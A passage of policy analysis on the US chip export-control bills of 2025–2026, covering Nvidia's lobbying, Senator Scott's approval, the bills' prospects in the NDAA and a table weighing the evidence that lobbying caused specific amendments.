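The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to Eastland, whose sources spoke anonymously, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip bills needed, and he gave it shortly before the hearing began. His approval was a setback for Nvidia, and it came too early for Huang's public testimony to have influenced it.

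As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law. The House committee had approved it as a separate bill, the Senate's version of the NDAA included it, and negotiators had reportedly agreed to keep it in the final version with minimal changes. Congress had not published that version, which the House and Senate still had to pass and Trump had to sign.

The chip measures' chances of passing looked good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it, because he wanted more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Before news of Scott's approval came out, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance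 that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent.

If Congress does not pass the bills by 3 January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic leaders would probably be receptive, but they might want different terms.

### What lobbying changed

The chip bills changed repeatedly between 2025 and the end of 2026. For most of the changes, public evidence shows who would benefit but not who asked for them.

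| Change | Evidence about its cause |
|---|---|
| Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act | Strong. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia led the opposition with White House support |
| The House sponsors added the kill-switch clause to the Chip Security Act | Circumstantial. It answered a common industry fear |
| The Chip Security Act came to accept audits in place of location checks, with longer deadlines | Circumstantial. The trade groups had complained about both points |
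| The Match Act would let companies service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning it | Circumstantial. ASML and other toolmakers benefit |
| The AI Overwatch Act gained limits on remote access | Strong. Mast said the White House added them, and Nvidia had reportedly lobbied against such limits |

The kill-switch clause shows why timing alone is weak evidence. It appeared in a July 2025 House draft, the same month seven trade associations wrote to the committee's leaders. Nvidia published its blog post against kill switches in August, so the post can't have prompted the clause. Nvidia or the associations may have asked for the clause privately, or the sponsors may have added it to win over colleagues.

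Industry probably had more to do with the move from compulsory location checks to a choice of methods. The June 2026 text addressed the associations' complaint about data centres with no internet connection, and Nvidia reported lobbying on the bill in each of the two quarters before the text appeared. But the Commerce Department would also have reason to want flexibility, since it would have to enforce the rule. The companies selling tracking technology seem to have had less success. Six of them wrote to congressional leaders ten days before Huizenga proposed the June text, which no longer required the kind of checks GeoComply sells.

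A concession late in the negotiations may have weakened the AI Overwatch Act. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Eastland's December account describes a ban of at least 18 months. They could also have seen competing drafts, since the Senate's July version already had an 18-month ban.

The industry's largest gain on the Chip Security Act may be delay. In August 2025 Huizenga drafted the Act as an amendment to that year's defence bill, but the amendment didn't become law. If Congress had included it, with its original 180-day deadline, in the law that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, exporters would have had to comply by mid-June 2026. Under the June 2026 text they would have until about December 2027, a year and a half later. Lobbying probably accounts for part of that delay, but many bills take two years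 to pass even when no one lobbies to slow them down.
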